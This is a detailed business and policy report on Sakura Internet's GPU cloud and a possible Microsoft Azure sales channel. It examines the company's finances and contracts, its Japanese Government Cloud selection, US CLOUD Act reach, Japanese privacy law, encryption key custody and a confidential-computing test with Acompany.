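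The latest figures found for July to September are forecasts. Sakura Internet expected sales of ¥22.5 billion and an operating profit of ¥2.2 billion for the half-year to September. Subtracting the first quarter leaves about ¥11.4 billion of sales and ¥970 million of profit for July to September. The full-year forecast leaves only ¥300 million of profit on sales of about ¥23 billion for the six months to March 2027. The company may have been cautious because it had cut its forecasts twice the year before. It had also warned in April about rising electricity and equipment prices, and expected higher electricity prices alone to add about ¥600 million to its costs for the year.

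The big B200 contract accounts for about a fifth of Sakura Internet's GPUs and a third of its computing speed. Those machines are unavailable until March 2028 unless the customer gives them up. The two public orders run until March 2027 and total ¥6.3 billion, about a third of the GPU infrastructure sales the company forecast for the year, although some of that money may pay for other services. Other customers were using the remaining GPUs in July, on terms Sakura Internet has not published, so some of those machines could become free sooner.

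### What an Azure sales channel could change

In its April presentation, Sakura Internet lists the Microsoft collaboration among the alliances and partner schemes meant to widen its sales channels. It already had 73 published sales partners for its cloud. In October 2025, while many of its GPUs were idle, it set up the Japan GPU Alliance, whose members can resell one another's computing capacity.

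The company's dependence on large contracts shows why another channel would be useful. Its April forecast of ¥18.4 billion in GPU infrastructure sales works out at about ¥3.4 million a year for each installed GPU. Suppose the B200 customer leaves in March 2028 and the 1,100 GPUs stand idle for a year. At the average rate, Sakura Internet would lose

1,100 × ¥3.4 million = about ¥3.7 billion

in sales, while most of the costs continued. That is more than its entire forecast operating profit for the current year.

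If Azure customers rented half of those GPUs at the same price and Microsoft kept 20 percent of the money, Sakura Internet would recover about ¥1.5 billion. The 20 percent is an illustration, since the companies have announced no terms, and rents for B200s may be much lower by 2028. But even recovering part of the revenue would make a visible difference to a company of this size. Revenue from many small Azure customers would also be unlikely to disappear in a single month, as revenue from one large customer can.

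The contract would determine how much risk the channel removed for Sakura Internet. If Microsoft reserved GPUs and paid for them whether or not Azure customers used them, Microsoft would carry the risk of idle machines. If Microsoft only listed the GPUs in Azure, Sakura Internet would still carry that risk and would gain only a better chance of finding customers.

Microsoft also has its own GPUs in Japan. In a weak market it would have good reason to fill those first, so a listing alone might bring Sakura Internet the fewest customers when it needed them most. Customers who require a Japanese operator would be the exception, because Microsoft's own data centres could not meet that requirement. The channel's value therefore depends heavily on how many such customers there are, and neither company has published an estimate.

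The Azure channel adds very little while every GPU is in use, because Sakura Internet would have to turn away a direct customer to serve one from Azure. It would probably also earn less if Microsoft took a share. A trial is still possible, since one eight-GPU server is less than 0.2 percent of its GPUs. But an Azure customer that wanted several hundred GPUs would have to wait for an existing contract to end or for new machines.

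Sakura Internet expects its next GPUs in January 2027, and the public orders are due to end in March. A larger service could plausibly begin in the first half of the year, although existing customers may renew and other customers may take the capacity first.

### Subsidies and the July investment

Sakura Internet plans to invest ¥113 billion in generative AI infrastructure by March 2031, and METI has approved up to ¥57.5 billion in support. The ministry approved the plan in two parts, first for around ¥13 billion of investment and later for around ¥100 billion. The company had 1,135 employees in March 2026, under METI's limit of 2,000, so it qualifies for the higher subsidy rate of one half.

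By March 2026, Sakura Internet had spent ¥52.1 billion of the planned total, including ¥7.8 billion on the two phases of container data centres. If half of the ¥52.1 billion qualified, the subsidy would be about ¥26 billion. Subsidy income was far smaller, at ¥617 million in the latest year and ¥160 million the year before, but the company may have received more than this. It states its investment before an accounting adjustment that deducts subsidies from the value of the equipment, so some of the support may appear in the accounts as lower asset values and lower depreciation. The total cash received so far remains unclear.

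The ¥26 billion purchase the board approved on 28 July covers Nvidia HGX Rubin NVL8 servers, which each link eight GPUs, and related equipment. Sakura Internet expects delivery in January 2027 but has not decided when the servers will enter service, according to 界面.

The number of GPUs is not public. The February batch of B200s cost about ¥12 million per GPU. At that price, ¥26 billion would buy around 2,100, and at twice the price about 1,060. Since each generation has cost more than the last, a reasonable guess is between 1,000 and 2,000. An order of that size could support a substantial Azure service, but one or two contracts like the one signed in February could also use all of it.

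The purchase is a large risk for Sakura Internet. Its equipment budget for the year was ¥19.8 billion without any next-generation GPUs. The purchase adds ¥26 billion, bringing the total to about ¥45.8 billion, slightly more than its forecast sales of ¥45.5 billion. The company had ¥15.4 billion in cash at the end of March, after a year in which it invested ¥18.4 billion more than its operations generated in cash.

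In the year to March 2025, the company raised much of the money for its expansion by issuing shares. This time it expects to rely mainly on loans from financial institutions, which it will have to repay even if customers don't come. If the equipment falls under the plan that METI approved, subsidies could eventually cover up to half of the eligible cost. Sakura Internet also warns in its securities report that global demand and supply problems can cause long waits for advanced chips and servers, some of which it has to buy abroad.

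A long-term commitment from Microsoft would make such a loan safer, but there is no sign that Microsoft made one. Sakura's own sales since February are enough to explain the decision.

### The Mitsubishi Heavy Industries memorandum

The November memorandum with Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, which クラウド Watch reported, commits the two companies only to studying modular AI data centres that would house GPUs. They have not announced a site, a budget or a construction date.

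Sakura Internet already has some experience with this approach from the containers at Ishikari. It was considering a third phase there, costing about ¥6.5 billion, and had budgeted ¥4.4 billion for a building to hold the containers' generators. Modules suit a company that has been hurt by buying too early, because it can add them as contracts come in instead of filling a large hall over several years. For the same reason, the memorandum could help Sakura Internet expand an Azure service later, but it does not increase the supply of GPUs in the meantime.

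### The share price and the size of Microsoft's pledge

Sakura Internet's shares reportedly rose 20 percent on 3 April. This is consistent with the earnings ratios in the securities report, which imply a price of about ¥2,480 at the end of March, and with the price of ¥3,050 on 13 April, according to japanir.jp. The later price may also reflect the ¥3.8 billion public order announced that day.

At the end-March price, the company was worth about ¥99 billion, so a 20 percent rise would have added roughly ¥20 billion, more than half a year's sales. Sakura Internet received none of that money, because investors were buying shares from one another. Investors did not know how many GPUs Azure customers might rent, at what price or when, and the company told them the same day that nothing specific had been decided. The rise therefore shows only that investors thought a deal with Microsoft had become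 more likely or more valuable.

Those expectations can be wrong. The shares reached ¥10,980 in the year to March 2024, during the first excitement over the company's cloud and AI plans. By March 2026 they had lost more than three-quarters of that value, and just before the Microsoft announcement they were near their lowest price of the year. They still traded at ¥3,025 on 29 May, but by then investors also had two large public orders and a forecast return to profit to consider.

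Microsoft's pledge of ¥1.6 trillion over four years averages ¥400 billion a year, about 11 times Sakura Internet's annual sales. Microsoft has not publicly allocated any of the pledge to Sakura Internet.

Sakura Internet's part in Microsoft's expansion is likely to be small. Its whole ¥113 billion investment plan, which runs to 2031, equals less than four months of Microsoft's average spending under the pledge. Microsoft could add far more GPUs to its own Japanese data centres than Sakura Internet could supply. Sakura Internet would be more useful to Microsoft as a Japanese operator for customers who insist on one, including public bodies that already know the company through the Government Cloud.

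## What the Government Cloud selection records show about Sakura Internet

The Japanese government has checked and approved Sakura no Cloud, Sakura Internet's general-purpose cloud. The records found do not show that it has approved the GPU services that Azure customers would be most likely to use. This matters because Microsoft Japan and Sakura Internet named public bodies among the intended users of their planned service. A ministry can already choose Azure or Sakura no Cloud through the Government Cloud, but it could not assume that a product combining the two was also approved.

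### What the Digital Agency selects

The Government Cloud is a set of private companies' clouds that meet the Digital Agency's technical requirements, plus tools the agency adds to control them. Ministries, local governments, independent administrative agencies and private operators of public information systems can all use it. They can choose a service without holding their own cloud tender, as Yamamoto (2025), the agency's Chief Cloud Officer, explained in *ガバメントクラウドでの生成AI活用とガバナンス*. Yamamoto's slides list usage as 44 in fiscal 2022 and more than 4,500 in July 2025. They don't give the unit, which is probably systems or environments.

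A December 2024 change in the law requires national bodies to consider the Government Cloud whenever they build a system and requires local governments to try to do so, according to the Digital Agency (2025). Neither has to choose a particular provider.

Selection therefore gives a company access to customers but does not guarantee it work, even if it meets every requirement. The agency signs a basic contract with each provider and sets the detailed terms in individual contracts. In its specification for the fiscal 2026 call, it warned applicants that the usage figures it gave them were estimates, not firm orders.

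### From conditional to formal selection

The Digital Agency invited applications from 12 September to 12 October 2023. Sakura Internet did not yet meet all the requirements but proposed to do so by the end of fiscal 2025 (31 March 2026). The agency judged the plan sound and selected Sakura no Cloud on that condition, according to its *Results of Public Offering for Government Cloud Eligible for Fiscal 2023*. Sakura Internet could not provide the service to Government Cloud users until it met every requirement.

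The agency then published checks on Sakura Internet's progress. In January 2024, some items were behind schedule, but the agency expected the company to catch up. It found no major delays in March and none that affected the overall plan in June, September or December, according to the Digital Agency's *Government cloud*.

On 27 March 2026, four days before the deadline, Sakura Internet (2026) announced that the agency had confirmed that Sakura no Cloud met all 305 technical requirements and had formally selected it. Microsoft announced its pledge a week later. The selection's timing may have helped Sakura Internet look like a credible partner, but it isn't evidence that the two events were connected, because the agency had set the deadline more than two years earlier.

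The agency also selected Sakura no Cloud in a separate call for fiscal 2026. Contracts under that call can run until 31 March 2031 for providers that have registered or given notice under Japan's telecommunications law, but end on 31 March 2027 for others, according to the Digital Agency (2025).

The English and Japanese versions of Sakura Internet's announcement differ on whether this second selection is conditional. In the English version, Sakura Internet's president, Kunihiro Tanaka, describes the company as "conditionally selected" for fiscal 2026. The Japanese version, *さくらインターネット、令和5年度および令和8年度 ガバメントクラウドサービス提供事業者に採択* (2026), omits the word "conditionally."

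It could be a translation error, but the rules for fiscal 2026 could also explain it. They add six requirements for generative AI to the 305 others. If a provider's AI functions are not yet covered by its registration under ISMAP, the government's security assessment programme for cloud services, it has extra time, until the end of March 2028, to add them. It may not offer those functions through the Government Cloud until it does, and the agency will cancel its contract if it misses the deadline. If this is the condition Tanaka meant, Sakura Internet has approval for its general cloud but still has work to do on its AI services.

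### What the requirements test

The agency divides its requirements into basic matters, basic services, and a third group that covers data linkage, data analysis and advanced security. The fiscal 2026 specification has six items on generative AI, compared with 16 on networks, 18 on monitoring and nine on user management.

The specification requires providers to develop and run the basic services themselves. They may use other companies' products for the third group, but they must take responsibility for any faults and have an outside auditor check the products. Sakura Internet's selection is therefore good evidence that it can build and operate a full cloud, including much of the control plane, which is harder than renting out servers.

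The specification also sets security and operating terms, including these:

- Japanese law governs the contract in principle, and disputes go to the Tokyo District Court.
- The provider must have data centres in widely separated parts of Japan, so that one earthquake or power failure does not stop the service.
- It must keep access logs and give them to the agency on request.
- It must normally give at least a year's notice before it closes a service.
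- When a contract ends, it must return the data in a widely usable format and erase its own copies.
- It must hold an international security certification and supply evidence from independent auditors.

These terms protect public customers and give private customers some reassurance about how Sakura Internet runs its general cloud. But the review relied largely on documents. Under the agency's fiscal 2026 application guidelines, staff checked written proposals against the requirements and, where necessary, held interviews or asked for more material. The agency has not published a test of how the service performs under heavy load.

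Selection also does not test data sovereignty. The agency applies the same criteria to Japanese and foreign companies, and the American providers Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle Cloud Infrastructure have all passed. If meeting the requirements settled concerns about foreign legal access, Azure's own selection would have settled them without Sakura Internet.

### Is Sakura Internet the only Japanese provider?

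As far as public records show, Sakura no Cloud was the only domestically developed service in the Government Cloud in early December 2026. The Digital Agency had called it "the only domestically developed cloud service for the Government Cloud" in *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models*, which announced a trial of Japanese language models. The announcement is undated, but *Japan government AI trial puts vendor know-how safeguards in focus* (Sekiguchi, 2026) reported on the trial on 13 July.

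Earlier records are consistent with this. In August 2025 the agency's list contained the four American services and Sakura no Cloud, whose selection was still conditional. Jiji Press' *Sakura Internet Formally Selected as "Govt Cloud" Provider* reported in March 2026 that the agency had chosen Sakura Internet and four major US companies for fiscal 2026, and that Sakura Internet was the first domestic provider. The four US companies were almost certainly the providers of the American services on the 2025 list.

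Searches up to early December found no later call for applications and no second Japanese provider. The latest mention of the selection they found is from 27 November, when *公共分野に「Backlogオンプレミス×さくらのクラウド」の選択肢 国産2社がタッグ* (Fukuzawa, 2026) described Sakura no Cloud as a service chosen in the fiscal 2026 call. The agency does not hold calls every year, and the previous one was in 2023, so Sakura could remain the only Japanese provider for some time.

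"Only" refers to successful applicants. The agency publishes the names of the services it selects and informs rejected applicants privately, so other Japanese companies may also have applied.

By comparison, the records found do not show that the agency has selected SoftBank's Oracle-based Cloud PF Type A. The agency has selected Oracle's own cloud, but that selection does not cover SoftBank's service. Providers must also develop their basic services themselves, which could make it difficult for SoftBank to apply, depending on how the agency treats licensed software.

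### Does the selection cover Sakura Internet's GPUs?

The agency selects services by name, and the service in every record is Sakura no Cloud. Sakura Internet sells whole GPU servers under the name Koukaryoku PHY, which クラウド Watch describes as a standalone GPU cloud service.

| Service | Position in the selection records |
|---|---|
| Sakura no Cloud | Selected for fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2026 |
| Koukaryoku PHY | Not named |
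| Sakura ONE | Not named |
| Sakura AI Engine | Not named, although Sakura Internet announces changes to it on the Sakura no Cloud website |
| Microsoft Azure | Selected |
| A linked Azure and Sakura Internet service | Does not exist yet |

The AI Engine is the least clear case. A shared website suggests that Sakura Internet treats the engine as part of the same product family, but does not prove that the agency assessed it. If the company's ISMAP registration does not cover the engine, government users would have to wait for it under the fiscal 2026 rules.

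Sakura no Cloud may also include some GPU machines, since the agency planned to run language models on it. Even so, the selection is not evidence of the quality of the thousands of GPUs in Koukaryoku PHY and Sakura ONE, the services best suited to training a large model. The main text of the specification sets no minimum number of GPUs, training speed or standard for the network between GPU servers.

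Public money reaches those GPUs outside the Government Cloud, for instance through Sakana AI's state-backed Geniac project. But a developer's choice of GPUs for that project is not a security approval of them.

### Why a linked product would need its own approval

Suppose a ministry wants to run an application on Azure and send confidential documents to a model on Sakura Internet's GPUs. The agency has approved Azure as Microsoft runs it and Sakura no Cloud as Sakura Internet runs it. It has not assessed the connection between Azure and the GPUs, the accounts that work on both systems, or the staff who would respond to a fault. Any of these could introduce a security weakness even if both clouds were secure.

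The fiscal 2026 rules allowed several companies to propose a combined service, but one had to lead and take final responsibility for technical control, billing and faults. Every company also had to be on the ISMAP list and sign the contract with the agency. Together, they had to submit an agreement on how they would divide responsibilities and costs. Microsoft and Sakura Internet have not published such an agreement.

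The lead company also had to supply all the basic services, and its partners could contribute only to the third group, which includes generative AI. If Microsoft led, Sakura Internet might therefore be able to contribute a language model it hosted, but ordinary rented GPU servers might count as a basic service that Microsoft had to provide itself.

Microsoft could instead offer Sakura Internet's machines as a third-party product within Azure. Users would need no separate contract with Sakura Internet and would get one bill, one support desk and one login. Microsoft would be responsible for outages. But it would also have to supply the outside audit, and this route, too, is open only to services in the third group.

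A ministry could select Azure and Sakura no Cloud separately through the Government Cloud and connect them, so it might not need a joint product. Sakura Internet won the contract to design and develop a network that links the Government Cloud's providers, and said it would gradually connect its own cloud. Once that connection is working, a public body could combine an Azure application with a model on Sakura no Cloud under existing approvals, although it would have to manage two environments.

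Azure also offers AI services without Sakura Internet's GPUs. Yamamoto's slides listed GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as available through Azure within Japan in October 2025. For a government customer, the main attraction of Sakura Internet's GPUs would therefore be that a Japanese company operates them.

### Government use so far

Sakura no Cloud became available for real government systems on the day of its formal selection, according to a summary of the Digital Agency's website by kiroku.today, a web archive. The agency's *Development Related to Provisioning, Deletion, and Emergency Access Functionality* (2026) is a tender, published on 7 April, for software to create and delete users' environments on Sakura no Cloud and to provide emergency access. Its *Technical Support for SAKURA Cloud of Government Cloud (FY2026)* (2026) is a June notice of a technical support contract without competitive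 bidding. Both notices are evidence that the agency was preparing for serious use and did not have all its usual tools in place when it selected the service.

The Digital Agency added Sakura no Cloud to the choices for a project on running local governments' systems in the Government Cloud, according to its *Second public call of the Study and Verification Project* (2026). Software companies that serve local governments could apply in April to try the service, starting between May and September. Participants could use only dummy data and had to delete it by the end of March 2027. The call does not show whether any company chose Sakura no Cloud.

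The government's first official use of Sakura no Cloud was to be a trial of Japanese AI models. GENAI, the government's own AI system for its staff, became available to about 180,000 employees in May 2026. It relied heavily on American technology. Its web application builds on software from Amazon Web Services, and in March its chat function offered models from Amazon and Anthropic. For the trial, the agency planned to run NTT Data's tsuzumi 2, Fujitsu's Takane 32B and Preferred Networks' PLaMo 2.0 Prime on Sakura no Cloud. It intended to have the environment ready by August and test the models in several rounds from September to November.

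In the tests, staff at the Digital Agency and several ministries would see answers from different models without knowing which model wrote each one, and pick the answer they preferred. The foreign models were to include Anthropic's Claude and Amazon's Nova, according to eWEEK's *Japan Tests Domestic LLMs Against Claude and Amazon Nova* (2026). In slides from September, the agency still described the trial as planned. It expected to publish a summary of the results in winter 2026, according to its *ガバメントAI（源内）で用いる国産の大規模言語モデル（LLM）の選定結果* (2026).

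Blind comparisons will test the models more than the cloud, so a staff preference for Claude's answers would be weak evidence against Sakura Internet's cloud. The agency has said it will also evaluate the cloud platform's usefulness, reliability and cost-effectiveness. Those findings would be more relevant to the Azure plan, especially if they include outages and response times.

Even a good result would not show whether Sakura Internet could keep hundreds of GPUs working together for weeks, because answering questions from a few ministries is a modest workload. Takane's name suggests that it has 32 billion parameters. The weights of a model that size need about 64 GB and would fit on a single H200 GPU, whereas the robot maker's training job needs several servers.

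The agency does expect others to run models on Sakura Internet. It plans to release free software in February 2027, including a kit for setting up a language model there and using it from GENAI. Local governments and companies could adapt the kit for their own systems, which might give Sakura Internet more public-sector AI work without Microsoft's involvement.

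## What law and technical tests show about control of the data

A service on SoftBank's or Sakura Internet's GPUs could keep a customer's data in Japan, on machines that a Japanese company runs. But Microsoft would still hold whatever the customer put into Azure, and American courts can order Microsoft to hand over data it controls anywhere in the world. The plan could therefore reduce a customer's exposure to American law but would not end it. The size of the reduction depends on a design the companies have not published.

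Data sovereignty here depends on where the data are, who operates the machines, who holds the encryption keys and whose courts can demand disclosure.

### Where the data are and who runs the machines

The robot maker could keep its footage and model weights at the partner's site, and any copies in one of Azure's two Japanese regions. Microsoft has not specified where it would keep the robot maker's account records for this service.

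The partner's staff would be closest to the data. In May 2026, Sakura Internet told a working group at the communications ministry that it does not look at customers' data, even where it technically could. It lets only a few necessary employees into its management systems, posts guards at its data centres and avoids publicising their exact locations. The company was describing Sakura no Cloud, not its GPU servers. Sakura sets these rules for itself, so a customer with very sensitive data might also want a technical barrier.

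Microsoft's staff might also be able to gain access if the service uses Azure Arc, which can install software on the partner's machines. The companies would have to settle whether only the customer can order an installation or Microsoft's administrators can too.

### How the CLOUD Act reaches data abroad

In 2013, American prosecutors obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Microsoft refused to hand them over and won on appeal in 2016. The Supreme Court was considering the case when Congress settled the question in March 2018 by passing the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act (CLOUD Act).

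The central clause, in section 103, applies to companies that provide electronic communications or remote computing services, including cloud providers. When American authorities make a valid demand, such a company must preserve, back up or disclose a customer's communications and records in its "possession, custody, or control", whether they are inside or outside the United States. Storing data in Tokyo therefore does not protect it from such a demand if Microsoft controls it.

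"Control" is the hardest of the three terms to apply. Some American courts ask whether a company has a legal right to obtain the data, while others ask whether it has the practical ability to do so. If Microsoft had a support account on SoftBank's cluster, and its contract let it repair faults but not copy files, it would probably not control the robot maker's footage under the legal-right test, but it might under the practical-ability test.

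The authorities normally need a warrant to get the content of communications, and a judge must first find probable cause that the data contain evidence of a crime. They can often get account records with a subpoena or a court order that has a lower standard of proof. The CLOUD Act does not require a provider to decrypt data for which it has no key.

The act could also apply to a Japanese partner directly. Richard (2025) noted in *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques*, a report for the French Senate's law committee, that the act can cover data held by non-American companies with American customers. An American court would first need jurisdiction over the company. SoftBank is probably more exposed than Sakura Internet, because its subsidiary SB Neo plans to rent out computing power in the United States.

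Richard said in December 2025 that a separate law, section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), lets American agencies collect foreigners' data from American cloud providers for intelligence purposes without a warrant, even when the servers are abroad. Congress was debating the law again in May 2026.

### Applying the law to the Azure plan

| Data | Who holds them | Could a US order to Microsoft reach them? | What the unpublished design would decide |
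|---|---|---|---|
| Footage and weights kept only on the partner's machines | Partner | Probably not, unless Microsoft can obtain them | Whether Microsoft can read the machines or use the keys |
| Weights or backups copied to Azure | Microsoft and the partner | Yes, though perhaps only in encrypted form | Whether the service makes such copies automatically |
| Prompts and answers in an Azure application | Microsoft, at least briefly | Yes, if Azure stores them | Where the application runs and what it saves |
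| Account records, access logs and bills | Microsoft | Yes | How much detail the partner reports to Azure |

The plan would help most with data that only the partner holds. If the robot maker rented the same GPUs from Microsoft, its footage would be in Microsoft's possession. If the footage were on Sakura Internet's machines, prosecutors would have to show that Microsoft controlled it or pursue Sakura Internet itself. They could also ask Japan for legal assistance, and Japanese authorities would handle that request under Japanese law.

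Copying data to Azure removes that advantage for the copied data, even if the original stays with the partner. For prompts that pass through Azure, the exposure depends on what the application saves. If it deletes each prompt after use, Microsoft may have nothing to hand over later. If the application keeps a history, the stored camera images are as exposed as any other file in Azure.

Prosecutors could obtain account records in almost any design with an Azure login, and these records are the easiest data for them to get. The customer can't prevent this by encrypting the records with its own key, since Microsoft has to read them to check logins and send bills.

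### Microsoft's defence

Microsoft France's president, Corine de Bilbao, testified under oath in May 2026 that Microsoft systematically contests demands for customers' data, in Europe and elsewhere (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). She said that the company passes demands on to the customers concerned and does not give governments customers' encryption keys or any way around its protections. She also said that Microsoft had won a case in an American federal court over a FISA order.

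De Bilbao said the CLOUD Act does not permit bulk or automatic access and that a judge must approve any demand for content. She said Microsoft has never disclosed a French public-sector customer's data to a foreign authority. For private companies, she reported one case in the previous three years but did not identify the company or its country.

Some of Microsoft's other commitments apply only in Europe. Under its EU Data Boundary, which it completed in 2025, it aims to store and process customers' data within the European Union and its close trading partners. It also promises in its contracts with European customers to respect EU law. The companies have announced no equivalent contract terms for the partners' GPUs in Japan.

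France also has a cloud, Bleu, that is more thoroughly separated from Microsoft than anything in the April announcements. Orange and Capgemini created Bleu, which uses Microsoft's technology but, by de Bilbao's account, is physically disconnected from Microsoft's public cloud. Microsoft owns no part of Bleu and has no operational control over it. SoftBank's Oracle-based cloud is closer to this model than the Azure plan is, because SoftBank runs the control plane itself. Disconnected Azure Local could also separate a Japanese site from Microsoft's cloud, though with fewer services.

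Such separation can be expensive. France's SecNumCloud security qualification includes protection from foreign laws. Qualified services cost about 25 to 40 percent more than the same provider's ordinary ones, according to French auditors' figures that Richard cited.

### What Microsoft told the French parliament

A year before de Bilbao's testimony, another Microsoft witness acknowledged the limits of these protections. The Sénat's *Convocation* (2025) lists a hearing on 10 June 2025 with Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, and Pierre Lagarde, its technical director for the public sector. Senators asked Carniaux to guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to foreign authorities without the French authorities' agreement. According to the inquiry's summary, the Sénat's *L'urgence d'agir pour éviter la sortie de route*, he answered,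 "No, I cannot guarantee it".

Microsoft can and does fight American orders in court, but Carniaux admitted to the senators that it might lose. PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* reported that he also told them Microsoft resists unfounded requests and that its transparency reports showed no affected European company. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* reported that Microsoft's representatives had admitted they "cannot oppose" an American order, which is misleading if it means that Microsoft cannot challenge one in court.

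In 2026, members of the National Assembly repeatedly asked de Bilbao whether Microsoft would have to hand over data once a judge had upheld a demand and all appeals had failed. She described the safeguards again, said she was not a specialist and offered a written answer. The inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, took the lack of a direct answer as a yes. Chatelain was almost certainly right, since an American company cannot lawfully ignore a final order from an American court.

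The two Microsoft witnesses' statements are compatible. Disclosure appears to be rare, but Microsoft cannot rule it out. Outsiders can't fully check how rare it is. At the same hearing, Google's representative said that US rules prevent companies from giving details of FISA demands, and that Google's transparency report gives only broad ranges, such as 0 to 500.

A robot maker worried about competitors probably faces less risk from an American criminal investigation than from a careless employee or a hacker. A ministry with diplomatic or defence files has more reason to worry about foreign intelligence agencies, so a record of few criminal demands does little to reassure it.

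### Japanese concerns and the rules on personal data

Officials in Japan had similar concerns before the Azure plan existed, and METI wrote them into its cloud policy and subsidy rules.

*Confidential Computing for Sovereign AI* (2026), a slide deck from the Japanese privacy-technology company Acompany, presents the problem as a commercial one. Acompany puts Japan's cloud and AI market at $120 billion in 2029 and estimates that confidentiality concerns will prevent providers from winning $30 billion of it. The estimate deserves some caution because Acompany sells a remedy. The company also complained that protected virtual machines were not available in "the Japan region", without naming the clouds. Sakura Internet had said a month earlier that it offered the technology on its general cloud, so the complaint was probably about foreign providers.

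Japan's main privacy law, the Act on the Protection of Personal Information, restricts the transfer of personal data abroad. Under article 28, a business normally needs a person's consent before it provides their data to a third party in a foreign country. It must first tell them which country is involved, how that country protects personal data and what safeguards the recipient has. There are two main ways to avoid the need for this consent:

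- The recipient is in a country that Japan's privacy regulator recognises as having equivalent protection. The regulator has recognised the members of the European Economic Area and Britain.
- The recipient maintains equivalent safeguards, for example under a contract. The sender must then check regularly that the safeguards work and that foreign laws do not undermine them.

These rules may not apply to ordinary cloud use. Under the regulator's guidance, a customer does not "provide" data to a cloud company if the company does not handle the personal data. This exception requires suitable contract terms and access controls. The customer must still keep the data secure and, if the servers are abroad, take account of the laws there. A foreign company that handles personal data through a business in Japan may also count as a domestic recipient.

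If the robot maker stored footage of its workers on Sakura Internet's machines, it would probably not be sending data abroad under article 28. Adding an Azure login wouldn't necessarily change that. But if Microsoft engineers in another country could open the footage to provide support, the robot maker would need to check the rules again.

The act would do little to protect the robot maker's trade secrets, because product drawings and force readings from a robot arm usually aren't personal data, though faces in the footage can be. The company would have to protect the drawings and readings through contracts, trade-secret law and encryption.

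Japanese law also cannot stop an American court from issuing an order. Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information lets a business disclose personal data without consent when a law requires it, but lawyers generally read this as covering only Japanese laws. Microsoft could therefore argue in an American court that compliance would break Japanese law. The CLOUD Act includes a procedure for such conflicts, but only for countries that have signed an agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia were the first to sign one, and Japan had none at the end of 2025. Without an agreement, Microsoft would have to rely on comity, the courts' older and less predictable practice of weighing another country's interests.

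### Who holds the keys

Encryption can protect data even when a court order succeeds. De Bilbao testified that Microsoft cannot supply readable data when the customer keeps the keys in its own vault and uses confidential computing, which protects data during processing. An order could then obtain the robot maker's weights only as 140 GB of unreadable data.

Where the keys are kept is therefore as important as the encryption. If Microsoft creates and stores the key, it can decrypt the data. A customer can instead create its own key and place it in the provider's key-management system, which gives the customer more control but leaves the key on the provider's equipment. The customer gets the strongest protection by keeping the key on its own hardware and releasing it only when needed, but if the customer loses the key, it loses the data.

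Richard reported that ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, does not consider encryption sufficient protection against foreign laws, because customers usually keep the keys in the cloud too. This is a good objection to most cloud encryption, but it is weaker when the customer holds the key outside the cloud.

Sakura Internet lets customers of Sakura no Cloud import keys they created into its key-management service or a dedicated hardware module. It told the ministry's working group that this protects data even from a malicious insider. The companies have not said whether keys under the Azure plan would be kept in Azure, by the Japanese partner or by the customer. If they were kept in Azure, data that never left Sakura Internet's building could still depend on a key that Microsoft held.

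Ordinary encryption protects files in storage and on the network, but not while a GPU is using them. To train or run a model, the server has to decrypt the footage and the weights, and an administrator with enough access could then copy them from its memory.

### How Sakura Internet and Acompany hid data from the operator

Confidential computing is meant to close that gap. On 23 June 2026, Sakura Internet and Acompany announced that they had run AI inference on an H200 server while hiding the data from the data-centre operator, クラウド Watch reported. They used the Koukaryoku PHY service, probably in Ishikari, where Sakura had installed H200s for the service (SAKURA internet, 2025).

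The companies combined Intel's TDX, which protects a virtual machine on the server's main processor, with Nvidia Confidential Computing, which protects the work on the GPU. They described the test as the first of this combination in a Japanese data centre.

TDX encrypts the virtual machine's entire memory. The processor decrypts data only inside the chip, so the software that manages virtual machines on the server can read only encrypted data. SAKURA internet noted in its slides that developers do not need to write special software, because the hardware protects the whole virtual machine. The H200 GPU blocks outside access to its memory instead of encrypting it, and data travel between the processor and the GPU in encrypted form.

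The customer also needs to know that the protection is switched on. Remote attestation gives it proof of which software is running, and on what hardware, before it sends anything confidential. With the robot maker's finished model, the process could work like this:

1. Sakura Internet's server starts a protected virtual machine with the software for running the model.
2. The processor and the GPU each produce a signed report. The reports contain digital fingerprints of the software and settings, which change if anyone alters them.
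3. The robot maker checks that the signatures come from genuine Intel and Nvidia chips and that the fingerprints match the versions it approved.
4. If everything matches, it releases the key to its encrypted weights. If anything differs, it sends nothing.
5. The protected machine decrypts the weights, receives encrypted camera images and returns encrypted answers.

The customer needs both reports because the protected areas on the processor and the GPU are separate. Intel describes a joint service with Nvidia that checks the two together, though its description is for the H100, the H200's predecessor. Acompany has published its own checking tool, Humane Attestation, as free software so that customers can inspect how it produces its results.

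Acompany reported that, in the Sakura Internet test, remote attestation worked on AI software inside the protected area. This is good evidence that the technology can run on GPUs Sakura Internet already rents out, but Acompany's slides include no speed measurement from that test. In a separate test with the electronics company NEC, confidential computing delayed the first part of a language model's answer by at most about 10 percent. That test used AMD's protection for the main processor instead of Intel's, so the delay at Sakura Internet could be different.

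### What remains exposed

The June test covered inference, but the robot maker also wants to train a model. Training it takes more than one server, so the company would need protection on every server and on the network between them. It would also have to measure how much this protection slows training, because the published results don't cover training across multiple servers.

Attestation also cannot make bad software safe. If an approved program saves every prompt to an unencrypted log, the chips will correctly confirm that the approved program is running, even though it leaks data. The operator can still see when a customer connects and how much data the customer sends.

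An operator with physical access to a server has other ways to reach its data. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device placed between the processor and its memory. They built the device for less than $1,000 and extracted secret keys from machines with Intel's and AMD's protections. With such keys, an attacker could forge proof that a server was protected. Because the attack requires tampering with the hardware, it would be hard to carry out unnoticed across a large data centre. But the June test was meant to keep out the data-centre operator, who has physical access, so customers still need guards, inspections and contracts.

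Confidential computing does not keep a service running either. Acompany acknowledges that technology can keep data secret and detect tampering, but that only their choice of supplier lets customers prevent someone else from switching off a service. A Japanese partner has an advantage here because the customer's data and GPUs would still be in SoftBank's or Sakura Internet's building if Microsoft had to suspend the customer's Azure account. The customer could keep working if its contract and login allowed access without Azure.

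The companies showed that Sakura Internet could prevent itself from reading data on its own server. They did not test a connection to Azure, and Microsoft had no announced part in the work. An Azure application that prepares prompts for the protected server could still read them before sending them, and could read the answers that came back.

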